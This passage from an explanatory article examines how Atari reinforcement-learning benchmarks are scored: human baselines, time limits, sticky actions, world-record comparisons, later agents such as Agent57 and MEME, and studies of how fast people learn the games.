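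Comparisons between agents can also do without a human. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), which introduced a way for DQN to learn more often from surprising experiences, tracked learning speed on a scale where Double DQN's best score during training was 100%. Wang and colleagues kept the human in their main comparison but limited the effect of weak human scores:

improvement = 100 × (new agent − old agent) / (the higher of human and old agent − random)

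In Breakout, the new agent scored 345.3 and Double DQN scored 418.5. On the ordinary human-normalised scale, the new agent is 254 percentage points worse, because the human averaged only 30.5. The paper's formula gives a decline of 18%, which describes the difference much better.

The old human scores are good enough for tracking progress between agents if papers name the table they use and use it consistently, but they are weak evidence that an agent plays better than people do. A researcher making that claim should test several players on at least the games where the agent's and human scores are close, and publish the players' scores alongside the traditional percentages.

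## Time limits, starting positions and other rules of the test games

DQN and the 2015 tester both played test games of up to five minutes. Later researchers let agents play for longer, started them from other positions and made the emulator less predictable. DeepMind's later human averages reflect some of these changes but not others, so an agent's human-normalised score can change a great deal even if the agent plays no better or worse.

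### Time limits

Researchers have mainly used a limit of 5 minutes of game time (18,000 frames), a limit of 30 minutes (108,000 frames) or no limit. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) used the 30-minute limit to test its improved version of DQN, also called Rainbow.

The time limit matters most in games where the agent never dies. Suppose an agent earns 1,000 points a minute indefinitely, while a person averages 4,000 points because their games usually end after a few minutes. If random play scores nothing, the same agent gets 125% with a five-minute limit and 750% with a 30-minute limit. If the person could also survive indefinitely and played under the same limit as the agent, the percentage would be about the same for either limit. A shorter limit therefore reduces the advantage of surviving longer and gives more weight to scoring speed.

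The five-minute limit seems to have helped DQN in Beam Rider, where it averaged 6,846 points to the tester's 5,775. In DeepMind's 30-minute test from human starts, DQN averaged 8,672 and the human averaged 14,961. The human's score more than doubled while DQN's rose by about a quarter, probably because the human survived longer.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, cite Atlantis and Enduro as games where a good agent never dies, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five. They also noticed that several strong agents had almost identical published scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball. All of these agents had reached the time limit, so the small differences between their scores were little evidence of which one played better.

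Toromanoff and colleagues measured the effect of the time limit by training Rainbow and their own variant, Rainbow-IQN, and recording scores after 5 minutes of play, after 30 minutes and without a limit. The results below cover 58 games and are record-normalised, meaning that 100% is the human world record rather than the tester's average.

| Time limit | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow, games above the record | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean | Rainbow-IQN, games above the record |
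|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

Removing the five-minute limit on test games raised Rainbow's median score by a fifth and its mean by two-thirds. The extra time therefore seems to have helped a lot in a few games but little in most, presumably because the agent usually died within five minutes.

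Toromanoff and colleagues argue for no time limit, because people set the world records over several hours. But a bug in the emulator can leave Battle Zone stuck, and even 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. Their benchmark, SABER, therefore ends a game after five minutes without a reward, or after 100 hours regardless. Long games also expose a fault in Asterix. The score counter rolls over at one million and the emulator reports a loss of a million points, so a strong agent can finish with a lower score than a weak one.

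The five-minute rule does not prevent every kind of stalling. In Bank Heist, agents learned to collect the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. Each bonus restarts the five-minute count, so in an unlimited test the agent could continue for 100 hours, which no person would. When the human reference is an average from timed games, the fairest approach is to give the agent the same time limit.

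*AtariBench* (2026), a test of AI models that process images and text, scores a fixed 30 seconds of play. It argues that playing until game over makes the score depend on how cautious the model is. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 177.9 in Phoenix, a space shooter, and 195.4 when a warning about bombs was added to the instructions. With a standard deviation of 106.6 over 30 runs, an average is uncertain by about 19 points, so this increase could be chance. Scores from 30-second games cannot be compared with the tester's averages.

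### Starting from a person's game

To test how agents would handle situations their own play might never have produced, Nair and colleagues started them from 100 positions in a professional's play of each game. Only the points the agent scored from there counted, and games had a 30-minute limit.

DQN did much worse from these human starts than from no-op starts. The table summarises its results on the 49 games.

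| DQN's results on 49 games | No-op starts | Human starts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Games at 75% or more | 29 | 19 |
| Games at 100% or more | 23 | 14 |
| Games below random play | 0 | 7 |
| Median | 93.5% | 47.5% |

DQN fell below 75% in ten games and did not rise above it in any. In one of the ten, Video Pinball, the percentage is meaningless because the human scored less than random play. The raw scores show that the other nine drops have more than one cause.

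| Game | DQN, no-op starts | DQN, human starts | Human, no-op starts | Human, human starts | Change in DQN's normalised score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alien | 3,069.3 | 570.2 | 6,875.4 | 6,371.3 | 43% to 7% |
| Asterix | 6,011.7 | 124.5 | 8,503.3 | 7,536.0 | 70% to −0.5% |
| Tutankham | 186.7 | 32.4 | 167.6 | 138.3 | 112% to 16% |
| Q\*bert | 10,595.8 | 4,589.8 | 13,455.0 | 12,085.0 | 78% to 37% |
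| Beam Rider | 6,845.9 | 8,672.4 | 5,774.7 | 14,961.0 | 120% to 57% |
| Enduro | 301.8 | 475.6 | 309.6 | 740.2 | 97% to 68% |
| Breakout | 401.2 | 303.9 | 31.8 | 27.9 | 1,327% to 1,149% |

In Beam Rider and Enduro, DQN scored more points than before but the human's score rose much more, so the longer time limit probably caused these games to fall below 75%. In the other seven games that fell below 75%, including Tutankham and Q\*bert, DQN's own score dropped even though the games could last longer.

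Part of that drop may not reflect DQN's skill. A position from late in a game may leave the agent with fewer lives or fewer points left to win. Machado and colleagues give the example of Pong, where an agent that takes over late can no longer score 21 points. Random play is a rough check on this effect. In Alien, its average score was 44% lower from human starts than from no-op starts, while DQN's was 81% lower. The starting positions probably explain some of DQN's loss in Alien, but not all of it.

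Van Hasselt and colleagues used human starts to test for memorisation, since an agent that had learned a fixed sequence of moves would fail from a new position. Double DQN was more robust than DQN in this test, and they concluded that it was not exploiting the emulator's predictability. Hessel and colleagues describe the gap between the two tests as a measure of how far an agent has "over-fit to its own trajectories". An agent can overfit in this way without memorising any sequence, because it has practised only in the situations its own play leads to.

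DQN is more likely to have rarely or never seen the positions a professional reaches than to have memorised long sequences of actions. It scored well in its 2015 test games even though 5% of its actions were random, which would have disrupted any long memorised sequence. In some games, the professional's positions may have included later stages with faster or different enemies.

A failure of this kind is a real weakness, but the test also favours the human. The starting positions reflect a human's style of play, and the human average probably comes from the same games, so the human was continuing from familiar situations. A symmetrical test would also start people from positions in DQN's games, which nobody appears to have done on the 49 games.

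Later agents lost ground from human starts too. Hessel and colleagues list these medians over 57 games:

| Agent | No-op starts | Human starts | Share of the no-op median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DQN | 79% | 68% | 86% |
| Double DQN | 117% | 110% | 94% |
| Dueling Double DQN | 151% | 117% | 77% |
| Distributional DQN | 164% | 125% | 76% |
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% | 69% |

DQN's medians here come from Wang and colleagues' later set of results, so they differ from those for the original 49 games. Rainbow had the highest median from both kinds of start, but its median also fell by the largest percentage when games began from new positions instead of no-op starts. Its lead over DQN shrank from 144 percentage points to 85, so a reader who sees only the no-op results would overestimate how much better it copes with new positions.

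### Memorised sequences and sticky actions

Machado and colleagues tested a program called the Brute to show how much an agent could gain by memorising action sequences in the predictable emulator. The Brute records the sequences it has tried and the points they earned. It repeats the best one so far, occasionally replacing an action with a random one, and adopts the new sequence if it scores higher. Because the emulator is predictable, one attempt is enough to establish a sequence's score. In an earlier test, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

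Their remedy was sticky actions. On each frame, there is a 25% chance that the emulator repeats the previous action instead of switching to the agent's new one. Once the new action has begun, it continues until the agent chooses another. A memorised sequence soon goes wrong under this rule. The chance that 20 changes of action in a row all happen on time is:

0.75^20 = 0.3%, or about once in 315 attempts

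The table shows average scores with and without sticky actions after 50 million frames of training, with the 2015 random-play averages for comparison.

| Game | Brute, without | Brute, with | DQN, without | DQN, with | Random play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 210 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 364 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 0 |
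| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 68 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 148 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute beat DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, the Brute's scores fell close to those of random play in all five games, while DQN's fell by at most 11%. Machado and colleagues both trained and tested DQN with sticky actions, so the experiment shows that DQN can learn without relying on exact repetition. It does not show how the 2015 networks, which were trained without sticky actions, would have performed with them.

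No-op starts are a weaker safeguard because up to 30 idle moves give a game only about 30 possible beginnings, and after that the emulator is as predictable as before. In Freeway, the idle moves have no effect. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones adds unpredictability throughout the game but can be too harsh. In Q\*bert, for example, a single wrong jump can take the player off the edge of the pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent can reduce this risk by choosing the idle move before it reaches the edge.

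Sticky actions do little to offset an agent's faster reactions. The average delay each time the agent changes its action is:

0.25 + 0.25² + 0.25³ + … = 1/3 of a frame, or about 6 ms

A person who takes 250 ms to react would hardly notice sticky actions. So although the older human averages come from games without sticky actions, they should still be a reasonable reference for agents tested with them.

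### Lives, buttons and clipped rewards

During training, DQN treated the loss of a life as the end of the game, so the target for a move that lost a life included no future points. In the earlier example of a shot with a target of 10.9, the target would be 1 if the shot also lost a life. This gave the agent a strong reason to avoid dying, even when it had lives left.

The human tester already knew that losing a life is bad, so the rule only gives the agent knowledge that people have without it. But it is unfair to other agents that train without the signal. Machado and colleagues recommend ending training games only at game over, partly because other research had found that the life signal can make an agent worse. Toromanoff and colleagues note that an agent without the signal can waste a long time doing nothing, because in many games the player has to press a particular button to continue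 after losing a life, and the agent may not have learned this.

DQN and Rainbow also chose only from the actions that have an effect in the given game. The stricter rule gives every agent all 18 joystick and button combinations, so the agent must learn which ones matter. The human tester had to do this too, but a person can work out a joystick quickly. Toromanoff and colleagues also favour using all 18 because the reduced set for some games changed between emulator versions, which made a Breakout result hard to reproduce.

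DQN counts every gain as +1, a practice known as reward clipping, which can lower an agent's score. In Bowling, a run of strikes earns one large reward, but with clipping it counts no more than knocking down a single pin. Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents learned to avoid strikes and spares and to knock the pins down one at a time. This may help explain why DQN averaged 42 points in Bowling, compared with the tester's 155.

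Newer agents can avoid this problem. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* compresses the agent's estimates of future reward roughly according to this formula:

compressed value = √(value + 1) − 1

A value of 1 becomes 0.4, 10 becomes 2.3 and 300 becomes 16.3. Large rewards are still worth more than small ones, but they no longer dominate learning.

### Choosing the best version of an agent

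An agent's play can get worse during training. In Machado and colleagues' experiments on 60 games, DQN scored highest at the end of training in only 35. In Asterix, it averaged 3,423 points after 100 million frames and 2,867 after 200 million. Reporting the earlier score would raise the result by 19%.

DeepMind reported the score of the best version of Rainbow, as it had for DQN. It retested both chosen versions in new games, so a single lucky test could not inflate the published score. But reporting only the best version still hides how unstable the training was. Machado and colleagues recommend reporting the average of the last 100 training games instead, which also shows how well the agent plays while it is still learning.

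### How much the stricter rules lower the scores

Machado and colleagues retrained DQN for 200 million frames under their recommended rules, with the same five-minute limit as in 2015. The table shows their results for five games, normalised using the 2015 human tester's scores.

| Game | DQN in 2015 | DQN under the stricter rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asterix | 70% | 32% |
| Beam Rider | 120% | 99% |
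| Freeway | 102% | 111% |
| Seaquest | 26% | 7% |
| Space Invaders | 121% | 45% |

Space Invaders would no longer count as human-level at the 75% threshold. Sticky actions probably explain little of the difference, because they barely changed DQN's Space Invaders score in the separate experiment. The other rules and variation between training runs probably account for much of it. The 2015 scores come from one run per game and the newer ones from five.

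Toromanoff and colleagues did the same for Rainbow with a 30-minute limit. They used sticky actions and all 18 joystick and button combinations, and did not tell the agent when it lost a life. On the record-normalised scale, Rainbow's median fell from the originally reported 4.20% to 2.61%, and its mean from 24.10% to 17.09%. The number of games in which it beat the world record fell from two to one.

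The median fell by 1.59 percentage points, almost as much as the 1.8 points by which Rainbow beat DQN under the stricter rules. Researchers who tested a new agent under the old rules and compared it with Rainbow under the stricter ones could therefore mistake the effect of the rules for an improvement almost that large.

The result does not show which rule mattered most. Toromanoff and colleagues also reported average scores from training instead of the best version's score and wrote their own implementation of Rainbow. They trained it only once on most games, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. When they repeated the training five times on 14 games, the median had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

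### Which rules recent papers follow

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use different rules. *Deep Double Q-learning* adopts the settings that Machado's group proposed and ends training games only at game over. *ANO* (2026) keeps no-op starts, the life signal and clipped training rewards. It also adds a 30-minute limit for Atlantis, because a good agent might otherwise never finish. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* also uses the life signal and starts games with up to 30 no-ops, but trains only on the sign of each reward.

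| Agent or paper | Time limit | Source of variation | Losing a life ends a training game | Actions | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 5 minutes | idle moves, 5% random actions | yes | those the game uses | best version, retested |
| Rainbow (2017) | 30 minutes | idle moves or human starts | yes | those the game uses | best version, retested |
| Machado and colleagues | 5 minutes | sticky actions | no | all 18 | last 100 training games |
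| SABER (2019) | none, but stops after 5 minutes without reward | sticky actions | no | all 18 | 100 training games |
| *ANO* | 30 minutes in Atlantis | idle moves | yes | not stated | last part of training |
| Wayfarer (2026) | 30 minutes | sticky actions | no | all 18 | last 10% of training |

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* compares Wayfarer with published results for Rainbow and another DeepMind agent, IQN, and states that both trained under easier rules, with the life signal, a reduced set of actions and no sticky actions. Wayfarer still outperformed them overall, and the difference in rules makes its lead more convincing.

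Wayfarer's human averages match those in the dueling table, which probably come from 30-minute games. If so, the agent and the human had the same time limit, although only the agent played with sticky actions.

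## World records as the baseline, and what later agents reached

Researchers usually test programs for Go, Dota 2 or StarCraft against champions, but they compare Atari agents with the average scores of DeepMind's tester. Toromanoff and colleagues argued that beating such averages does not show superhuman play, and proposed human world records as the baseline. On their scale, 0% is still random play, but 100% is the best recorded human score.

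They took the records from the Twin Galaxies website in July 2019 and found one for 58 of their 61 games, all but Double Dunk, Elevator Action and Tennis. On the ordinary human-normalised scale, the records have a median of 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%. The paper describes the human averages behind these figures as a beginner's scores and credits them to Mnih and colleagues, but they match the dueling table.

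The median is a better guide to the gap than the mean, because Video Pinball alone accounts for 85% of the sum used to calculate the mean. The record in that game is 89,218,328 points and the human average is 17,668, which puts the record at about 4.6 million percent. Without Video Pinball, the mean falls to about 14,700%.

Space Invaders shows what the change of baseline does to a single result. Rainbow-IQN, the agent that Toromanoff and colleagues built, averaged 10,110 points:

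dueling table: 100 × (10,110 − 136) / (1,669 − 136) = 651%

world record: 100 × (10,110 − 136) / (621,535 − 136) = 1.6%

### Rainbow-IQN on the record scale

Rainbow-IQN adds IQN to Rainbow. IQN estimates the range of possible future rewards for an action and how likely they are, rather than only their average. After 200 million frames of training per game, Rainbow-IQN's median score was 3.1% of the record scale, and it beat the record in 4 of the 58 games: Asteroids, Atlantis, Defender and Up 'n Down.

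Toromanoff and colleagues sort results into five classes. The table uses these classes for the 54 games that have both a record and a human average in the dueling table. The last column classifies that human average as if it were an agent's score.

| Class | Share of the record scale | Rainbow-IQN, games | Dueling table's human, games |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Failing | below 1% | 11 | 20 |
| Poor | 1 to 10% | 24 | 20 |
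| Medium | 10 to 50% | 6 | 10 |
| Fair | 50 to 100% | 9 | 4 |
| Superhuman | above 100% | 4 | 0 |

The human tester's median would be 2.3%, slightly below Rainbow-IQN's. Rainbow-IQN also outscored the tester in 38 of the 54 games. The agent therefore still beats the tester on the record scale, but the scale shows that beating the tester is little evidence of how an agent compares with the best human players.

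In three of the four games above the record (Asteroids, Atlantis and Defender), Rainbow-IQN was still playing and gaining points after 100 hours. Toromanoff and colleagues treat such a score as infinite and enter it as 200% to keep the mean finite. These three games contribute about 10 of the 31 percentage points in Rainbow-IQN's mean. Capping endless games at 100% would lower the mean from 30.9% to 25.7% without changing the median.

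Under the rule, very different performances also count as equal. At the pace of its first 30 minutes, Rainbow-IQN would pass the Atlantis record after a little over six hours and the Asteroids record after about 33 hours. In Defender it averaged 24,926 points in 30 minutes, so at that pace it would need about 120 hours to reach the record of 6,010,500, longer than the 100-hour limit. Defender seems to count as superhuman only because the rule assigns an infinite score to endless play.

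More training helped in some games. Toromanoff and colleagues also trained a version with ten players running in parallel, which gathered about 1.2 billion frames. The Asterix score rose from 28,015 to 274,491, or from 3% to 27% of the record scale. The Space Invaders score reached 24,183, still only 4% of that scale.

Some of the remaining gap comes from what people understand about a game before they have scored a point. In River Raid, shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, but collecting it lets the player fly for longer. The agents did not learn to treat fuel as useful, so they soon ran out and died.

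### What a world record measures

A record is one person's best game, often after years of play, while Rainbow-IQN's score is an average over 100 consecutive games. This alone can put a record far above the same player's average. The player in the earlier example survives each wave of enemies 95% of the time and so completes 19 waves on average. Over 10,000 games, the player's best result would typically be about 190 waves, ten times the average, even if the player never improved. An agent that averaged 10% of that record would be playing as well as the player, but its score would be on the border between "poor" and "medium".

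Luck of this kind does not explain the whole gap. The median record is 44 times the human average, and in most games Rainbow-IQN averaged less than a tenth of the record. But the class names are too harsh. A fairer test would compare the agent's average with the record holder's average over many attempts at each game.

Records also depend on the rules people played under. Atari cartridges often had several game variations, and the console had difficulty switches. Toromanoff and colleagues do not give the settings or hardware behind each record. Such differences may be why sources disagree. Zhang and colleagues also used Twin Galaxies in 2019 but listed the Seaquest record as 294,940, while Toromanoff and colleagues list 999,999. With the lower figure, Rainbow-IQN's result in Seaquest would rise from 4.7% to 15.8%, and the game would move from "poor" to "medium".

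Seven of the records, including the one for Seaquest, are 999,999 or 1,000,000. These are probably the highest scores the counter can show, or the point at which players stopped, so the best players might have gone further. In Pong, Boxing and Bowling, the listed record is a perfect score, which an agent can equal but not beat. Toromanoff and colleagues had to estimate the records for Boxing, Enduro, Pong and Skiing from other measures, such as playing time or distance travelled.

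Even so, beating the tester does not make an agent superhuman in the ordinary sense of the word if somebody has scored 40 times as much in the same game. But the record is a poor definition of "human-level", because hardly anyone could reach it.

### Above the human average in all 57 games

After DQN, agents quickly improved their average scores but kept failing in the same few games. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to outscore the human average in all 57 games of the standard set. This set overlaps with the one Toromanoff and colleagues used, but it includes Surround, for example, and leaves out Carnival and Pooyan.

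Agent57 tackles two causes of failure. To keep exploring in games with few rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, it gives itself a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations:

training reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

The bonus is larger when the screen differs from those the agent has seen in the current game, and larger still when it differs from those seen throughout training. The value β sets how much weight novelty gets.

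In other games, the reward arrives long after the action that earned it, and Skiing is the extreme case. Each gate the player misses on the way downhill adds five seconds, but the agent receives the penalty only at the end of the run. With DQN's discount factor of 0.99, a reward just under seven seconds away counts for 37% of its full weight. With 0.9999, the highest discount factor Agent57 can use, the same is true of a reward about 11 minutes away.

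A very high discount makes learning unstable in many games, so no single setting suits them all. Agent57 instead learns 32 ways of playing, each with its own β and discount. Before every game, a controller chooses one, favouring those that have recently scored well but still trying the others. In Skiing the controller soon settled on a high discount, while in Gravitar it began with exploration and later moved to long-term planning.

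Agent57 passed the human average in 51 games within its first 5 billion frames, or about 2.6 years of play. The last six took much longer, and Skiing required 78 billion frames. Agent57's published scores are the highest averages it reached during training, which is a generous way to report them. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues cite the objection based on world records and say their result does not mark the end of Atari research.

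Two years later, Kapturowski and colleagues did the same with MEME, a modified Agent57, using 390 million frames, or 75 days of play. MEME uses each recorded game to train all 32 of its ways of playing at once, whereas Agent57 trained only the one that had produced the recording. MEME also calculates its learning targets with the current network instead of an older copy, so new discoveries spread faster through its estimates. To keep this stable, it ignores updates that would push an estimate too far from the older copy's. Removing this change hurt performance more than removing any other.

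The 200-fold saving over the whole set depends on each agent's slowest game. The median saving per game was 35-fold, ranging from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing. Kapturowski and colleagues chose MEME's settings using eight of the 57 games, including Skiing and Montezuma's Revenge, so part of the saving may come from tuning on the hardest games. MEME still needed about 900 times the 2015 tester's two hours of practice.

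Kapturowski and colleagues collected the results in the table. DeepMind's MuZero agent plans with a learned model of the game, and its later agent Muesli achieves similar scores without planning ahead during play. The last column gives the 5th percentile, so only about three of the 57 games have a lower score.

| Agent | Frames per game | Games above the human average | Median | Mean | 5th percentile |
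|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MuZero | 200 million | 49 | 1,006% | 2,856% | 28% |
| Muesli | 200 million | 52 | 1,077% | 2,523% | 15% |
| MEME | 200 million | 54 | 848% | 3,305% | 100% |
| MEME | 1 billion | 57 | 1,185% | 4,087% | 119% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 51 | 2,041% | 4,998% | 0% |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 57 | 1,933% | 4,766% | 116% |

MuZero has the highest median and mean scores but learned almost nothing in its worst games, even after 20 billion frames. Agent57 and MEME avoided such failures but scored somewhat lower on other games. Their results are stronger evidence of human-level play across the whole set.

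### Counting broken records

Other researchers adopted the world records as a target. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, which first appeared in 2021, describes GDI, an agent that adjusts how it explores during training, and reports that it broke 22 records after 200 million frames. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) raised the count to 24 with LBC, an agent that blends several learned ways of playing into one and learns which blend works best. LBC used 1 billion frames.

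These counts are far above Rainbow-IQN's four, and GDI reached its total with the same number of training frames. Toromanoff and colleagues' description of agents as far behind the best humans is therefore out of date for a large share of the games. But even LBC's 24 games are fewer than half of the 57, so it would be wrong to claim that agents generally surpass the best people on Atari.

The number of broken records shows little about how an agent performs on the remaining games. An agent that reaches 99% of a record gets no more credit than one that reaches 1%, and even a perfect game of Pong cannot break the record. By contrast, a few games with low human averages can produce most of GDI's mean human-normalised score of 9,620%. That mean is twice Agent57's, but GDI's median, 1,146%, is well below Agent57's.

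Both scales remain in use. Lin's *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) charts Atari progress by mean and median on each, while the 2026 paper on Wayfarer compares its agent with human averages.

### Five games under two baselines

The next table shows how the result for a game depends on the agent and the baseline. DQN's percentages use its 2015 scores and the tester's averages from the same paper. Rainbow-IQN's use the dueling table, with a 30-minute limit when compared with the human average and no limit when compared with the record. Agent57 and MEME beat the human average in every game, so the last column gives the lowest position they could have on the record scale. Their actual scores may be much higher.

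| Game | DQN, tester | DQN, record | Rainbow-IQN, human average | Rainbow-IQN, record | Agent57 and MEME, record |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout | 1,327% | 46% | 600% | 20% | above 3.4% |
| Video Pinball | 2,539% | 0.03% | 23,098% | 1.4% | above 0.002% |
| Frostbite | 6% | 0.06% | 233% | 2.2% | above 0.9% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | above 0.4% |
| Skiing | not tested | not tested | 33% | 31% | above 92% |

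Video Pinball scores change most with the baseline. The game gave DQN its highest percentage relative to the human tester, but that score is practically zero relative to the world record. On Frostbite, the result depends on the agent as well as the baseline. DQN failed by either standard, while Rainbow-IQN more than doubled the human average but stayed near the bottom of the world-record scale.

Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing were among the last games in which Agent57 passed the human average, but that average is much further from the world record in Montezuma's Revenge. The human average there is 4,753 points and the record is 1,219,200, so an agent can pass the average with less than 1% of the record score. In Skiing, where scores are negative because they count time, the human average is −4,337 and the record is −3,272, so any agent that beats the average is close to the record.

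### Simplified versions of familiar games

Both baselines measure an agent on the exact game it practised. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the game becomes easier. They built HackAtari, software that changes values in the console's memory while a game runs. In Pong, for example, it can hold the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. HackAtari offers more than 224 variations of 33 games.

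Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games. The agents had trained on the original versions for 200 million frames and did not learn during the tests. They included DQN, several of its successors, and IMPALA, which uses a larger network. The table gives the interquartile mean of the raw scores for two of them.

| Game | Change | DQN, original | DQN, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed |
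|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Freeway | all cars stand still | 27 | 0 | 33 | 35 |
| Kangaroo | no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 | 19 | 6,244 | 0 |
| Frostbite | ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 | 198 | 281 | 0 |
| Pong | opponent stops after its shot | 19 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Breakout | paddle and ball in red | 123 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Boxing | player's boxer in red | 92 | −2 | 94 | −3 |
| Space Invaders | shields moved three pixels | 4,173 | 475 | 11,514 | 8,252 |

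In Pong, DQN goes from winning easily to losing heavily when the computer opponent stops moving. This happens because agents work out where the ball is by looking at the opponent's paddle, which normally moves up and down with the ball, as earlier work by some of the same researchers had found.

For the human comparison, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people online (the paper gives both 128 and 134), without selecting for professional players. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. In 13 of the 15 games, people scored higher on the variation. They scored slightly lower in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that chase the player, and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where it added a new maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary deep learning agents, lost more than half its score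 on the variation in 10 of the 15 games.

The size of this contrast depends partly on the study's design. Blüml and colleagues chose variations on which most agents did badly and people were likely to cope. People always played the variation last, so some of their improvement may come from practice. They could also adjust their play during those 15 minutes, while the agents could not learn. A better-controlled study would let some people play the original twice and give some agents 15 minutes of further training on the variation.

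These objections weaken the claim about the size of the gap more than the finding that agents fail. A player who understands Kangaroo should not drop from thousands of points to 19 when the enemies disappear, even though there are no longer points to earn by punching them. The colour changes are weaker evidence, because training on a single colour scheme does not teach a network that colour is irrelevant. Agents that received a list of objects instead of the raw picture coped well with new colours, but most still failed when the rules or movements changed.

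A high score on either scale therefore shows that an agent has mastered one version of a game, and "solved" should mean no more than that. Blüml and colleagues did not test Agent57, MEME, GDI or LBC, so their study does not show whether the strongest agents rely on similar shortcuts. These agents' training did no more to discourage shortcuts than DQN's did, because they were also trained and tested on the same version of each game.

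## How fast people learn the games and what they already know

People who have never played an Atari game usually make progress on it within minutes, while DQN trained for about 38 days on each game. Some psychologists take this as evidence that people and networks learn in different ways. But people start with knowledge that DQN lacked, so researchers have tried to work out how much of the difference in learning speed that knowledge explains.

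### The Frostbite argument

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) bases its case on Frostbite, where DQN's human-normalised score was 6%. The player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting ice floes and has to enter the finished igloo before time runs out. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue. Fish are worth extra points. Falling into the water or meeting a polar bear is fatal.

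DQN trained on 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, while the human tester had two hours. Lake and colleagues compared DQN's and the tester's scores with those of two improved versions of DQN. One learned more often from surprising experiences, and the other also used the dueling network design.

| Agent | Hours of play | Share of the tester's score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random play | none | 1.5% |
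| DQN | 924 | below 10% |
| DQN with improved replay | 2 | below 3.5% |
| DQN with improved replay | 116 | 19% |
| DQN with improved replay | 231 | 46% |
| DQN with improved replay | 924 | 83% |
| DQN with improved replay and dueling networks | 924 | 96% |

These figures are shares of the tester's score, without subtracting the score from random play. The improved versions almost closed the gap in score within about a year, so DQN's poor result in Frostbite was not a basic limit of this kind of learning. The improved agent still needed more practice than people did, and after two hours of play its score was close to that of random play.

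Two of the researchers also tried Frostbite. After watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube, one scored 3,520 points after five minutes of practice and 7,810 after 15. The other scored 4,060 after five minutes and 6,710 after at most 20. The tester's average was 4,335. Lake and colleagues call these experiments informal, and researchers writing about the game are not typical beginners.

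Lake and colleagues also argue that people learn something more flexible than how to score points. A person who knows Frostbite could immediately try to lose as fast as possible, catch as many fish as possible or beat a friend by only a few points, although Lake and colleagues did not test people on these goals. DQN would need retraining for each goal, because its network is designed to estimate only future score.

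### Human learning curves

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, collected data on beginners. They chose Frostbite and Venture, in which people outscored a fully trained version of Double DQN, and Amidar and Star Gunner, in which the agent outscored people. They recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person a game they had not played before. Frostbite had 71 players, Venture had 18, and Amidar and Star Gunner had 19 each.

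Everyone had to play for at least 15 minutes. The researchers told players only which keys to use and that they should work out the rest. Each player received $2, plus a bonus of up to $2 that depended on their scores.

Players beat random play within the first minute. Within 15 minutes, they reached the 2015 tester's level in three of the four games and had made substantial progress toward it in the fourth, Amidar. In every game, they passed the scores the agent reached after 46 and 115 hours within a few minutes.

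However, the human curves show each player's best score so far, while the tester's line is an average of about 20 games. A best score can rise but never fall, even if the player learns nothing. With the 30% spread assumed in the earlier example, the best of ten games is typically 46% above the average, so a player who averages 68% of the tester's score would appear to have caught up with the tester. Ten games is a realistic number for Frostbite, where a fairly good game in this study lasted 86 seconds.

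This bias weakens the claim that beginners matched the tester in 15 minutes, and the paper does not give the share of players who did. But the bias cannot explain most of the improvement in Frostbite. Players' first games averaged 356 points, so reaching the tester's level meant a twelvefold increase.

### The manual, the video and the blurred screen

Tsividis and colleagues then changed what Frostbite players knew before their first game or saw while playing. One group read the original instruction manual and answered a short questionnaire about it. Another watched a recording of one game whose score was higher than 79% of those in the first experiment. A third played with the birds, fish, crabs and clams blurred into generic blobs. The last column of the table gives the results on the human-normalised scale, using the 2015 tester's average.

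| Condition | Players | Average first-game score | 95% confidence interval | Human-normalised score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 | 7% |
| Blurred objects | 63 | 417 | 216 to 618 | 8% |
| Watched a game | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 | 25% |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 | 42% |

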